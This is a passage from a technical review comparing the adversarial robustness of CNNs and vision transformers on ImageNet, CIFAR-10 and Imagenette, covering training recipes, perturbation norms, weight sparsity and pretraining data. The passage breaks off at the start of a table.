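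Weight decay had an even larger effect. With heavy augmentation and the usual weight decay of 0.05, ConvNeXt-T led ViT-S 47.5% to 44.0%, and lowering the value to 0.005 changed little. At 0.5, ConvNeXt-T fell to 27.5% and ViT-S to 37.2%, so the transformer led by 9.7 points. Yet ConvNeXt-T had reached 44.4% under the light recipe, which also uses 0.5. The value is presumably harmful only in combination with something else in this recipe, probably the heavy augmentation, since both are forms of regularization. Someone who copied 0.5 from the earlier paper for consistency, without testing other values, would have reported a large win for the transformer.

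Comparing each network with its best of the three augmentations comes closer to tuning each one separately with equal effort. ConvNeXt-T then leads ViT-S by 3.2 points after 50 epochs, 47.5% to 44.3%. The lead would probably shrink in a longer run, because ViT-S tends to gain more from extra training.

The recipes also differed in some respects. The released ViT-S weights came from the DeiT project and the ConvNeXt-T weights from that network's own developers, so each network had been pretrained with a recipe designed for it. Only the runs from random initialization avoid this, and in those ConvNeXt-T led by 5.3 points without the stem and 3.2 with it. However, 50 epochs of adversarial training from scratch with only random crops is a poor recipe for both networks, and it may be worse for the one that learns more slowly. Singh and colleagues also modelled their heavy augmentation on ConvNeXt's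 standard training, which could have favoured the CNN in the later steps, though probably not by much, because ConvNeXt's recipe is close to DeiT's.

### Convolution or layout?

ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S differ in patch size and resolution as well as in attention. ConvNeXt-T starts with small patches and lowers the resolution in stages, as ResNet does, while ViT-S starts with large patches and keeps the same 14 × 14 grid in all twelve blocks. The third network in the study, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, can help separate the effects of layout and attention. It has the same patch size and constant grid as ViT-S and about as many parameters (22.3 million), but it relates the patches with convolutions instead of attention.

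| Recipe | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | ViT-S with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 31.7% | 31.8% | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| with clean pretraining | 38.9% | 39.1% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| and heavy augmentation | 38.5% | 39.2% | 42.1% | 44.0% |
| and 300 epochs | 44.2% | 44.0% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Without the stem, the two networks were never more than 0.7 points apart. With it, ViT-S led at every step, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Both networks used the same stem design in this comparison, whereas ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T used different ones.

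Comparing Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ViT-S is the closest test of attention alone in the literature covered so far, and attention does not appear to reduce robustness. If convolutions made ConvNeXt-T more robust, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S should also have beaten ViT-S, but it did not. ConvNeXt-T's advantage more likely comes from its staged layout and small initial patches, perhaps helped by its six million extra parameters. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S also responded to the recipe much as ViT-S did. It gained a lot from clean pretraining, little or nothing from heavy augmentation at 50 epochs, and a lot from the longer run. The slow response to augmentation therefore seems to come from the constant-grid layout, not from attention.

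### Larger models

Singh and colleagues applied the recipe with clean pretraining and heavy augmentation to two larger pairs. At 50 epochs the results were as follows.

| Pair | Parameters (ConvNeXt / ViT) | Without stem | Lead of ConvNeXt | With stem | Lead of ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S | 28.6 / 22.1 million | 46.5% / 39.2% | 7.3 points | 47.5% / 44.0% | 3.5 points |
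| ConvNeXt-S and ViT-M | 50.1 / 38.8 million | 52.3% / 47.2% | 5.1 points | 52.4% / 48.8% | 3.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B | 88.6 / 86.6 million | 54.3% / 50.0% | 4.3 points | 54.4% / 52.6% | 1.8 points |

The CNN's lead was smallest for the largest pair, with or without the stem. This may be because bigger transformers cope better with this recipe, or because the pairs are not equally well matched. The CNN has about 29% more parameters than the transformer in the small and medium pairs, but only 2% more in the large pair. ViT-B also uses about 14% more operations per image than ConvNeXt-B, whereas ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T use nearly the same number.

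Training the large pair with the stem for 250 epochs raised ConvNeXt-B to 56.14% and ViT-B to 54.66%. ConvNeXt-B's 1.5-point lead is about the same as the lead in the small pair after 300 epochs.

ConvNeXt's lead also held up at other image sizes and at a larger attack budget. All these networks trained on 224 × 224 images but were somewhat more robust on slightly larger ones. With a stem and the best test size for each network, ConvNeXt-T led ViT-S in robust accuracy by 50.8% to 49.3%, and ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B by 57.3% to 55.8%. Singh and colleagues then trained the small pair for another 25 epochs at a budget of 8/255. Under attack at that budget, ConvNeXt-T had 29.6% accuracy and ViT-S had 28.2%. A ConvNeXt lead of about 1.5 points is therefore a fair description of the fully trained models with a stem under the type of attack they trained against, but the transformers did better under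 $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.

### Swin and the claim that transformers benefit most

Singh and colleagues did not have enough computing time to train Swin, which lowers resolution in stages as ConvNeXt does but uses attention. They listed two large models from concurrent work, a Swin-B at 56.16% and a ConvNeXt-B at 55.82%. The difference is 17 images out of 5,000.

Both models come from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), who built ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 models, in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They adversarially trained the networks in the table below themselves, all with a three-step attack at 4/255. They tested the networks on 1,000 images. These images seem to have been a little easier than the usual 5,000, since the same Swin-B scored 57.3% on them.

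| Network | Optimizer and epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD, 95 | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | SGD, 95 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 | SGD, 95 | 72.4% | 46.7% |
| ViT-S | AdamW, 300 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | AdamW, 300 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | AdamW, 300 | 77.3% | 54.3% |
| Swin-S | AdamW, 300 | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | AdamW, 300 | 77.2% | 56.8% |
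| Swin-B | AdamW, 300 | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | AdamW, 300 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | AdamW, 300 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues write that adversarial training on transformers "performs much better than CNNs". The table supports this only if "CNNs" means ResNets, and the ResNets had a different recipe. They were trained for less than a third as many epochs, with SGD and step decay, because some of the newer training methods did not suit them. If they used the usual ReLU, that would also have reduced their robustness, although probably by less than with a one-step training attack.

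It is unclear whether the ResNets were trained with the same augmentation as the transformers. Liu and colleagues state in their appendix that the remaining settings were the same for both, which would include RandAugment, MixUp and Random Erasing. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), who reused four of the models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, confirm the shorter SGD schedule for ResNet-101 but say the other three models had stronger augmentation. The comparison is unfair in either case, because heavy augmentation over 95 epochs may be too much for a ResNet, and lighter augmentation would be another unmatched setting.

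ConvNeXt did share the transformers' recipe, and the large advantage disappears in that comparison. Swin led ConvNeXt by 1.3 points at the small size, 0.5 at the base size and 2.2 at the large size. On the usual 5,000 images, the lead at the large size is only 1.1 points. Later in the paper, Liu and colleagues call CNNs competitive though slightly worse, and they credit modern design features, such as larger filters and fewer normalization layers, rather than self-attention. This conclusion is better supported than the sentence in their introduction.

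Even these small leads may be partly due to the recipe. Liu and colleagues chose their training settings on Swin-S, adding one at a time and measuring accuracy under AutoAttack. The basic recipe reached 48.7%. Adding RandAugment raised that to 49.7%, then MixUp to 54.9%, label smoothing to 55.4%, and averaging the weights during training to 55.6%. Every value of weight decay they tried made Swin-S less robust, so they used none. They then trained ConvNeXt and ViT with the settings that had worked best for Swin. Since weight decay and augmentation could each change the winner between ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, a lead of a point or two under a recipe tuned for one family is weak evidence that the family is more robust.

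The gap between Swin-B and ViT-B is harder to explain by tuning. Both are transformers, but they were 7.6 points apart, while Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B were within half a point of each other. The networks that lower the resolution in stages did well whether they used attention or convolution, which agrees with the near-tie between ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. The size of the gap is still specific to this recipe, because ViT-B's 49.7% is well below what it can do. ViT-B had reached 50.0% on the usual 5,000 images after only 50 epochs with clean pretraining, and 54.7% after 250 epochs with a stem.

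The benchmark also makes it less clear why ConvNeXt collapses. ConvNeXt evidently trained well here with RandAugment, MixUp and Random Erasing and without clean pretraining, at least at the small and base sizes. The recipe had no CutMix or weight decay, and it used one more attack step than Singh and colleagues did. Any of these choices, or the lower peak learning rate of 0.0005, might explain why training succeeded.

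### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tended to fine-tune existing networks instead of training new ones from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares many pretrained networks after the same short adversarial fine-tuning, and ranks them by their combined placings. In the ranking for five epochs of fine-tuning of all weights, CNNs take the top four places:

| Rank | Network | Starting weights | Fine-tuning method |
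|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-T | adversarially trained | TRADES |
| 2 | ResNet-50 | adversarially trained | ordinary adversarial training |
| 3 | ConvNeXt-T | adversarially trained | ordinary adversarial training |
| 4 | ResNet-50 | adversarially trained | TRADES |
| 5 | DeiT-S | standard training | ordinary adversarial training |
| 6 | ViT-B | standard training | ordinary adversarial training |

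TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes the network for changing its prediction between the clean and the perturbed image.

The table's top four networks were already robust before fine-tuning, as the third column shows, so their lead is not a clear win for CNNs. DeiT-S started from non-robust weights and ranked first among the networks that did. ViT-B came second in that group, ahead of a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on a much larger collection of images and captions. A "ViT-S" fine-tuned with the same method as DeiT-S, but starting from weights from standard training on ImageNet-1k, placed 18th overall. DeiT-S and ViT-S normally have the same architecture, so the 13-place gap between them most likely reflects how their developers trained the starting weights. Although the fine-tuning was matched, the earlier training mattered at least as much as the choice between a CNN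 and a transformer.

A shared method can also fail altogether on one architecture. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that ViT-B/16 did worse on CIFAR-10 under every adversarial training method in the study, including TRADES and a new one. The paper attributes this to the transformer's noisy gradients, which make the training attack inaccurate, and suggests that such methods need to be adapted for transformers. The result may not hold on ImageNet.

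Leaderboards are weaker evidence, because the developers of each entry choose their own model size, data and recipe. The newest entries in the ImageNet table of *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, date from 2024. Two Swin-L models lead the table with 59.68% and 59.56%, and the best CNN is a ConvNeXt-L with 58.48%. The second Swin-L and the ConvNeXt-L are the large pair from Liu and colleagues, so the top of the table largely repeats their result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reached 71.0% with a model of about a billion parameters trained on about a billion images. Its lead over the table's top score is roughly ten times the difference between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

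## Does the ranking hold for perturbations not used in training?

Nearly all the adversarially trained networks compared so far were trained and tested on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but a real attacker isn't limited to those. Researchers use the term "unseen threat model" for a type of perturbation that appears in testing but not in adversarial training. CNNs and transformers often rank differently under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

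### What each budget allows

The $\ell_1$ length of a perturbation is the sum of the sizes of all its changes. Singh and colleagues tested their networks with an $\ell_1$ budget of 75, an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, on colour values between 0 and 1. Each of these budgets allows changes that the other two forbid:

| Change to a 224 × 224 image | $\ell_1$ length | $\ell_2$ length | Largest single change | Allowed under |
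|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 values move by 4/255 | 2,361 | 6.1 | 4/255 | $\ell_\infty$ only |
| 2,500 values move by 10/255 | 98 | 1.96 | 10/255 | $\ell_2$ only |
| 75 values go from 0 to 1 (25 black pixels turn white) | 75 | 8.7 | 1 | $\ell_1$ only |

A linear classifier shows why robustness to one of these attacks need not carry over to another. If its preference for the correct class is a weighted sum of the colour values, with weights $w$, the most an attacker can shift that preference is

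$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w^\top\delta = \epsilon\|w\|_1, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} w^\top\delta = \epsilon\|w\|_2, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_1 \le \epsilon} w^\top\delta = \epsilon\max_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose classifier A gives every colour value a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, while classifier B gives 1,000 of them a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and the rest a weight of zero.

| Classifier | Shift under $\ell_\infty$ | Shift under $\ell_2$ | Shift under $\ell_1$ |
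|---|---|---|---|
| A, many small weights | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B, few large weights | 1.6 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

If both start with a preference of 3 for the correct class, A withstands all three attacks, but B withstands only the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone would still favour B, because that attack shifts B less than A.

Croce and Hein (2021) explain in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are the two extremes for linear classifiers. A linear classifier that withstands $\ell_1$ attacks up to a budget of $\epsilon_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks up to $\epsilon_\infty$ also withstands $\ell_2$ attacks up to about $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. Croce and Hein expect this to hold approximately for neural networks too.

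### The 2021 pair again

The tie between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S holds only for the type of perturbation used in training. Singh and colleagues ran AutoAttack on both in all three norms, along with other networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

| Network | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_2$, 2 | $\ell_1$, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU (2021 pair) | 35.54% | 18.16% | 3.90% |
| DeiT-S (2021 pair) | 36.56% | 41.40% | 21.82% |
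| ResNet-50 with ReLU, three-step training | 33.18% | 18.88% | 3.82% |
| XCiT-S12, light recipe | 41.78% | 46.20% | 22.72% |
| ConvNeXt-T, light recipe | 44.40% | 45.32% | 21.76% |

DeiT-S kept more than twice the accuracy of ResNet-50 under $\ell_2$ attack and more than five times its accuracy under $\ell_1$. Croce and Hein found the same pattern in a separate test, where DeiT-S kept 40.1% accuracy under $\ell_2$ and ResNet-50 kept 15.6%. Their $\ell_1$ budget of 255 was much larger, and accuracy fell to 3.1% for DeiT-S and 0% for ResNet-50.

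GELU had brought ResNet-50 level with DeiT-S under $\ell_\infty$, but it apparently did not improve robustness to $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ attacks, against which the three-step ReLU network did just as well. Extra depth helped only a little, with a ResNet-101 reaching 25.6% under $\ell_2$ and 6.6% under $\ell_1$.

However, ConvNeXt-T (last row of the table) did better than DeiT-S under $\ell_2$ and equally well under $\ell_1$. It was also within a point of XCiT-S12, a transformer trained with the same recipe. CNNs are therefore not weaker in general, and the 2021 gap comes from something about ResNet-50 or its recipe. The two are hard to separate because DeiT-S was trained with a different recipe.

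The gap is also easy to shrink. Croce and Hein gave both networks one more epoch of adversarial training, using either an $\ell_1$ or an $\ell_\infty$ attack on each batch. They more often used the attack that was currently causing more errors.

| Network | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_2$, 2 | $\ell_1$, 255 | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, before | 68.2% | 36.7% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
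| ResNet-50, after | 60.1% | 29.2% | 42.1% | 24.5% | 22.6% |
| DeiT-S, before | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| DeiT-S, after | 62.6% | 32.2% | 46.1% | 24.8% | 23.6% |

The $\ell_2$ gap fell from 24.5 points to 4.0, and the two networks were only one point apart against all three attacks combined. ResNet-50 lost more clean accuracy in the process (8.1 points, compared with 3.8 for DeiT-S), but its architecture evidently does not prevent it from resisting several kinds of attack.

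### Modern recipes and the convolutional stem

Singh and colleagues also measured the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ robustness of ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S after each step of their shared training recipe. Each cell lists accuracy under $\ell_2$, then $\ell_1$.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 28.9% / 8.8% | 35.5% / 15.1% | 40.2% / 18.6% | 39.2% / 20.4% |
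| with clean pretraining | 42.4% / 18.9% | 34.5% / 12.6% | 42.4% / 19.7% | 47.1% / 23.2% |
| and heavy augmentation | 38.1% / 14.9% | 37.3% / 16.2% | 47.8% / 24.6% | 47.1% / 25.9% |
| and 300 epochs | 38.0% / 14.9% | 37.5% / 15.1% | 48.4% / 24.5% | 50.4% / 26.7% |

Without the stem, the transformer had no consistent advantage. ViT-S led clearly from random initialization, ConvNeXt-T led clearly after clean pretraining, and after 300 epochs they were practically tied. With the stem, ViT-S led at every step under $\ell_1$, but the lead under $\ell_2$ switched between the models three times.

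Heavy augmentation made the plain ConvNeXt-T 4.9 points more robust under $\ell_\infty$ but 4.3 points less robust under $\ell_2$. Its final $\ell_2$ robustness of 38.0% is 7.3 points below its result with the light recipe, although its $\ell_\infty$ robustness was higher. A developer who tunes only for the training attack could lose robustness to other perturbations without noticing.

After 300 epochs, the stem added 10.4 points under $\ell_2$ for ConvNeXt-T and 12.9 for ViT-S, far more than the gap between the two models. Singh and colleagues tried several stems for ConvNeXt-T. In a stem with two convolutional layers, shrinking the first layer's filters from 7 × 7 to 3 × 3 raised accuracy from 38.8% to 47.8% under $\ell_2$ and from 18.7% to 27.7% under $\ell_1$, but lowered it from 47.6% to 46.2% under $\ell_\infty$. This is good evidence that the first layers affect robustness to unseen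 attacks, because the rest of the network stayed the same. Smaller filters are not always better, since some ViT-S stems with 7 × 7 filters did better under $\ell_1$ than the chosen design with 3 × 3 filters, though worse under $\ell_\infty$. The researchers leave open why the stem helps.

Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, the CNN with ViT-S's patch size and constant grid, is again the closest test of attention. With the stem and 300 epochs, it reached 49.2% under $\ell_2$, compared with 50.4% for ViT-S, and 27.9% under $\ell_1$, compared with 26.7%. It led ViT-S under $\ell_1$ at all four steps, so ViT-S's robustness to $\ell_1$ attacks doesn't seem to come from attention.

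The transformer's advantage is clearer in the largest models:

| Pair | Stem | Epochs | ViT, $\ell_2$ / $\ell_1$ | ConvNeXt, $\ell_2$ / $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-M and ConvNeXt-S | no | 50 | 49.02% / 29.20% | 43.84% / 19.52% |
| ViT-M and ConvNeXt-S | yes | 50 | 50.56% / 28.12% | 50.88% / 25.64% |
| ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B | no | 50 | 52.14% / 33.12% | 48.52% / 23.70% |
| ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B | yes | 50 | 54.38% / 31.20% | 50.06% / 24.76% |
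| ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B | yes | 250 | 56.30% / 32.06% | 49.12% / 23.34% |

In the longest run, ViT-B led ConvNeXt-B by 7.2 points under $\ell_2$ and 8.7 under $\ell_1$, although ConvNeXt-B was slightly ahead under $\ell_\infty$. The extra 200 epochs helped ViT-B under both unseen attacks and slightly hurt ConvNeXt-B. Singh and colleagues concluded that neither architecture is the clear winner.

Swin-B uses attention, but its results were closer to those of the convolutional ConvNeXt-B than to those of ViT-B. The ARES-Bench version of Swin-B reached 47.9% under $\ell_2$ and 23.9% under $\ell_1$, ahead of the same benchmark's ConvNeXt-B at 44.7% and 21.2%. As under $\ell_\infty$, networks that lower the resolution in stages perform similarly, whether or not they use attention.

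### Twenty architectures on small datasets

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind ARES-Bench, made the broadest comparison in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, each for 100 epochs with AdamW, a weight decay of 0.05, a cosine schedule and a batch size of 128. The training attack was $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 8/255, with 15 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, however, the learning rate was 0.001 for the CNNs and 0.00025 for some transformers. The CIFAR-10 models ranged from 0.7 to 56 million parameters.

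They tested each network with PGD in all three norms and with $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack. Their main measure was worst-case accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$W(f,\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\right].$$

The table lists nine of the 20 networks. PVTv2 is a transformer that lowers resolution in stages, CoAtNet and CvT combine attention with convolution, and VGG is an older and simpler CNN than ResNet.

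| Network | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | CIFAR-10, worst case | Imagenette, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% | 52.7% |
| CoAtNet | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% | 43.9% |
| ViT | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% | 31.8% |
| MLP-Mixer | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% | 38.9% |
| VGG | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% | 44.7% |
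| Swin | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% | 32.4% |
| WideResNet | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% | 42.5% |
| ResNet | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| CvT | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 48.6% |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet beat PVTv2 by 7.2 points under the attack used in training but trailed it by 18.3 points under an $\ell_2$ attack. Liu, Tang and colleagues concluded that transformers often generalize better to unseen attacks, while CNNs tend to overfit the training attack. The result was similar when they replaced ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, although ResNet's worst-case accuracy rose from 14.3% to 21.6%.

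The overall tendency is real, but it has large exceptions. CvT came last on CIFAR-10 and third on Imagenette. VGG came fourth on Imagenette, while ViT came thirteenth. MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer have no attention, yet both beat every CNN on CIFAR-10.

WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels, but it led ResNet by 42 points on Imagenette. That lead nearly disappeared when Liu, Tang and colleagues added AutoAugment, a learned set of image distortions, and gradually raised the training budget and number of attack steps over the first 20 epochs. WideResNet's accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack rose from 46.7% to 59.6%, but its worst-case accuracy fell from 42.5% to 5.7%. PVTv2 reached 56.5% with the same changes. The training recipe therefore mattered as much as the architecture for at least one CNN.

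The $\ell_1$ scores are also probably too high. The $\ell_1$ budget on CIFAR-10 was 40, and ResNet kept 15.9% accuracy. Croce and Hein used a stronger attack on several $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNets and WideResNets with a budget of only 12, and none kept more than 10.8%. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so PGD probably missed many $\ell_1$ perturbations that would have fooled the network. This matters less for the worst-case ranking, because most networks did worse under $\ell_2$ than under $\ell_1$.

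On ImageNet, Liu, Tang and colleagues compared only two models, a ViT and a ResNet-101. The ViT led by 2.4 points under $\ell_2$, 1.5 under $\ell_1$ and 2.9 under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack. This ViT was somewhat more robust overall but had no special advantage against unseen attacks.

### Does weight sparsity explain the difference?

Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute the transformers' better generalization to sparse weights, meaning that many weights are close to zero, and they credit attention for the sparsity. Their argument starts from a bound on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. Lower complexity guarantees a smaller gap between training and test performance. For linear classifiers whose weights have an $\ell_p$ norm of at most $\Theta$, the complexity under adversarial training satisfies

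$$R(\hat{\mathcal{F}}) \le R(\mathcal{F}) + \epsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $R(\mathcal{F})$ is the complexity without attacks, $d$ the number of colour values and $n$ the number of training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Under an $\ell_2$ limit on the weights, $d^{1-1/p}$ is about 55, and under an $\ell_1$ limit it is 1. Because an $\ell_1$ limit favours sparse weights, they infer that sparsity improves generalization.

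This bound limits the generalization gap between training and test images under the same $\ell_\infty$ attack. The factor $d^{1-1/p}$ arises because such an attack can shift a linear score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The bound does not establish whether robustness carries over to $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacks. In the earlier example, classifier B, which had the sparser weights, was the one that failed under those attacks. A second theorem covers a simplified transformer, but its proof treats attention as approximately linear, so it doesn't reveal any effect specific to attention.

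Liu, Tang and colleagues define a network's sparsity ratio as the share of its weights smaller than 1% of the largest weight. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.63 for PVTv2, 0.65 for ViT and 0.15 for ResNet. Across the 19 networks with a valid ratio, its rank correlation with worst-case accuracy is about 0.66. But BoTNet, the sparsest at 0.77, ranked only thirteenth, and VGG was twice as robust as ResNeXt although both had a ratio of 0.12. The ratio is also fragile, because a single very large weight makes all the others count as small.

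A causal claim needs experiments that change sparsity and little else. Liu, Tang and colleagues tried two:

- **More sparsity in a CNN.** They penalized the $\ell_1$ norm of ResNet's weights during training. Worst-case accuracy rose by about 2 points, while ResNet trailed the best transformers by almost 20.
- **Less sparsity in transformers.** They removed weight decay, which lowered worst-case accuracy from 33.5% to 33.0% for PVTv2 and from 32.2% to 30.2% for CoAtNet. Weight decay affects more than sparsity, and accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ fell too.

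Both effects go in the predicted direction, but they are far too small to explain the gap between the architectures. Sparsity may contribute a little to the gap, or it may only correlate with whatever causes it.

The evidence that attention matters is somewhat better. CoAtNet has four stages, and the last three can each use attention or convolution. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports all eight combinations. The four with attention in the third stage had worst-case accuracies between 30.0% and 32.2%, and the four without it between 25.9% and 27.6%. But the version with no attention at all reached 27.6%, higher than the three with attention only in other stages. It also beat ResNet by 13.3 points, so CoAtNet kept about three quarters of its lead over ResNet when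 convolution replaced all the attention. The published version lists only four of these combinations, which makes the benefit of attention look more consistent than it was.

Patch size had a larger effect than any of these changes. When Liu, Tang and colleagues reduced PVTv2's patches from 4 × 4 pixels to single pixels, its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack rose from 38.2% to 46.6%, while its accuracy under $\ell_2$ fell from 35.8% to 23.5%. PVTv2 still used attention, but its pattern of accuracy across the two attacks was now much like WideResNet's. The researchers suggest that small patches make a transformer rely on local texture, as CNNs do, and so fit the training attack more closely.

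## How do pretraining data and small datasets change the answer?

Extra training images have done little for the adversarial robustness of networks that get only standard training. They help a great deal when developers add them to adversarial training. When developers use them only to pretrain a network before adversarial training, the effect depends on the size of the dataset used for adversarial training. CNNs and transformers do not always benefit equally from extra data, so the effect of unequal data can look like a difference between architectures.

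### More images before standard training

The transformers in the early comparisons had often trained on far more images than the CNNs, so their robustness might have come from the data. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, the later version of their early paper, included two CNNs pretrained on even more data than the transformers. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001.

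| Network | Images before ImageNet-1k training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 70.0% | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d variant) | none | 77.6% | 13.2% |
| ResNeXt (32x4d) | 100 million | 80.3% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 940 million | 81.2% | 8.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 million | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| DeiT-B/16, distilled version | none | 81.8% | 42.7% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | none | 76.7% | 59.8% |

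The two CNNs with extra data were about half as robust as the two without it, although they were more accurate on clean images. Among the three transformers, the one with 14 million extra images was the least robust. The most robust one used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

Extra data is an unlikely explanation for the transformers' lead in this study, since the CNNs trained on the most data were among the weakest models. But we can't conclude from the table that pretraining lowers robustness, because these are released models with different recipes.

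In a better-controlled test, Tang and colleagues trained several architectures with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k and kept all other settings the same. Pretraining lowered the combined score against all their attacks for both CNNs and ViTs but made both more robust to natural shifts.

Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counts only images the model classifies correctly without an attack. Without pretraining, ViT-B/16's combined score was 22.3%, which corresponds to 14.8% of all test images. If pretraining had raised its clean accuracy to 80%, a score of 18.5% would also correspond to 14.8% of all test images. The result is good evidence that ImageNet-21k pretraining did not help much, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

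Larger training sets do seem to help somewhat against other kinds of attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks use no gradients and have no size limit. They include geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur and artistic renditions. The attack success rate (the share of correctly classified images that an attack makes the model misclassify) fell with the number of training images $N$:

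$$\text{success rate in \%} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} N.$$

The formula predicts that ten times as much data lowers the success rate by 3.2 points, while a model ten times as large lowers it by 13.4. The largest dataset had about 18,000 times as many images as the smallest, and the formula predicts a drop of only 13.5 points across that range. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59). The formula does not correct for this, so the effect of data alone could be even smaller.

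The quality of the data may also matter. DINOv2-G, a transformer trained without labels on a curated collection, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates. The 36 models differ in too many ways to support a comparison of CNNs with transformers.

### Starting weights for adversarial training

On ImageNet, starting adversarial training from weights already trained on clean ImageNet-1k images made both architectures more robust without any extra images. Singh and colleagues tested whether starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about eleven times as many images, and then trained on ImageNet-1k would improve robustness further.

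| Network | Epochs of adversarial training | AutoAttack, ImageNet-1k start | AutoAttack, ImageNet-21k start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 46.5% | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| ViT-B | 50 | 50.0% | 49.6% |

The differences are at most 0.4 points and go in both directions, so extra pretraining data gave neither network a real advantage. What the networks learned from the larger collection may no longer have mattered after 50 or more epochs of adversarial training on 1.28 million images.

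Starting weights have a larger effect on small datasets. Mo and colleagues adversarially trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. When it started from random weights, the network stayed at about 30% accuracy under attack, even on its training images. Pretraining on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k raised its AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points on average, though ImageNet-21k helped slightly less than ImageNet-1k. Results on Imagenette were similar.

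This improvement is harder to interpret than the one on ImageNet, where the clean start uses the same images as the adversarial training that follows. On CIFAR-10, the clean start adds about 25 times as many images as the dataset contains, so the gain could come from the additional images, the easier start or both. The experiment did not include a run with standard training on CIFAR-10 alone followed by adversarial training, which would help separate the two effects.

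### CIFAR-10 and Imagenette

Mo and colleagues compared transformers with CNNs of roughly similar size, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the CNNs were more accurate on CIFAR-10, but the transformers led by a larger margin on Imagenette.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
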